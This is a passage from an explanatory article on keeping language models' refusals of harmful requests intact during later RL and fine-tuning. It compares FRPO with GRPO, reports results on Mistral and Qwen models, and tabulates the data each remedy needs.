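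FRPO also distributes penalties differently. Suppose four answers to a harmful request earn rewards of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0, where the third is an awkward refusal and the fourth complies. The table compares their weights in the update, assuming fresh samples and leaving out FRPO's correction for small groups.

| | Good refusal | Good refusal | Awkward refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.05 | −0.65 |
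| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | +0.19 | +0.19 | +0.16 | −0.55 |

GRPO slightly penalises the awkward refusal, while FRPO rewards it almost as much as the good ones and penalises only compliance. FRPO's approach could reduce the kind of displacement that Razin and colleagues saw when training penalised one refusal in favour of another, though the researchers did not test this.

Researchers trained a Mistral and a Qwen chat model on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, once with GRPO and once with FRPO. The two methods produced similar safety scores. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or on school maths. Afterwards, the FRPO models refused harmful requests more often than the GRPO models, especially Mistral after maths training. They also learned the new task as well as the GRPO models did. After maths training, the FRPO version of Mistral solved 56.2% of the test problems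 and the GRPO version solved 55.5%.

FRPO also protected maths skills. After RL, one copy of a Qwen maths model trained with GRPO and another trained with FRPO each solved 73.0% of a set of competition problems. After both were fine-tuned on code, the GRPO copy solved 42.3% and the FRPO copy solved 64.5%, while their programming scores were almost identical.

In a later RL stage, the researchers trained the safety-tuned Mistral models with GRPO on 15,000 general prompts, using a reward model to score helpfulness. The answers grew longer, and the models began to answer harmful requests in more detail. Safety declined in every model, but less in those that had been trained using FRPO with a smaller λ. Those that had been trained with a larger λ or with plain GRPO became slightly more helpful, so no version was best at both in this test. The later stage used both rewards and penalties, and the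 researchers did not separate their effects.

FRPO avoids the main gap in KL anchoring because its guarantee measures change on the safety stage's own prompts. But the guarantee holds only if later training stays within the chosen distance on those prompts, and nothing forces it to. Most of 48 fine-tuning runs with different settings stayed within the distance the researchers had planned for, and those that exceeded it also ruined the model's helpfulness.

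Zhao and colleagues intervened even earlier, before any chat training. They had a base model write structured notes and reasoning about harmful and ordinary requests, then trained it on the versions a judge model approved. For Qwen3-4B, the rate of successful attacks fell from 34.1% to 6.6%. In the GRPO comparison above, models trained this way kept much of their safety even without safety prompts and rewards. Leaving these out may have mattered less partly because the models were already safe and had less to gain from the mixture.

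### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Old data | Reference model | Control of an earlier stage | Safety evidence from later RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL anchoring | No | Yes | No | Only averaged with other tests |
| Replay of successful trajectories | Saved during the run | No | No | None |
| Safe answers to imitate | Prompts and answers | No | No | None, supervised training only |
| Logit matching on safety prompts | Prompts and answers | Yes | No | None, supervised training only |
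| Live safety reward | Prompts and a grader | No | No | Higher safety than without it |
| FRPO | No | No | Yes | Slower loss, slightly less helpful |

Cross-stage distillation needs prompts and an earlier checkpoint for each behaviour, so it suits a developer that ran the whole pipeline. FRPO requires no work from later developers, but only the original model's developer can apply it.

The remedies can also work together. Sabbaghi and colleagues took 5% of their safety prompts, had each trained model write new answers to them, and added these to the later maths fine-tuning. With this replay, FRPO preserved safety better than GRPO.

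A company that adapts someone else's open model usually has the weights but not the original safety data. It can still collect harmful prompts and record the model's answers before training begins. It can then replay those answers during training and use them as a baseline for later safety tests, although they will include any harmful answers the original model gave.
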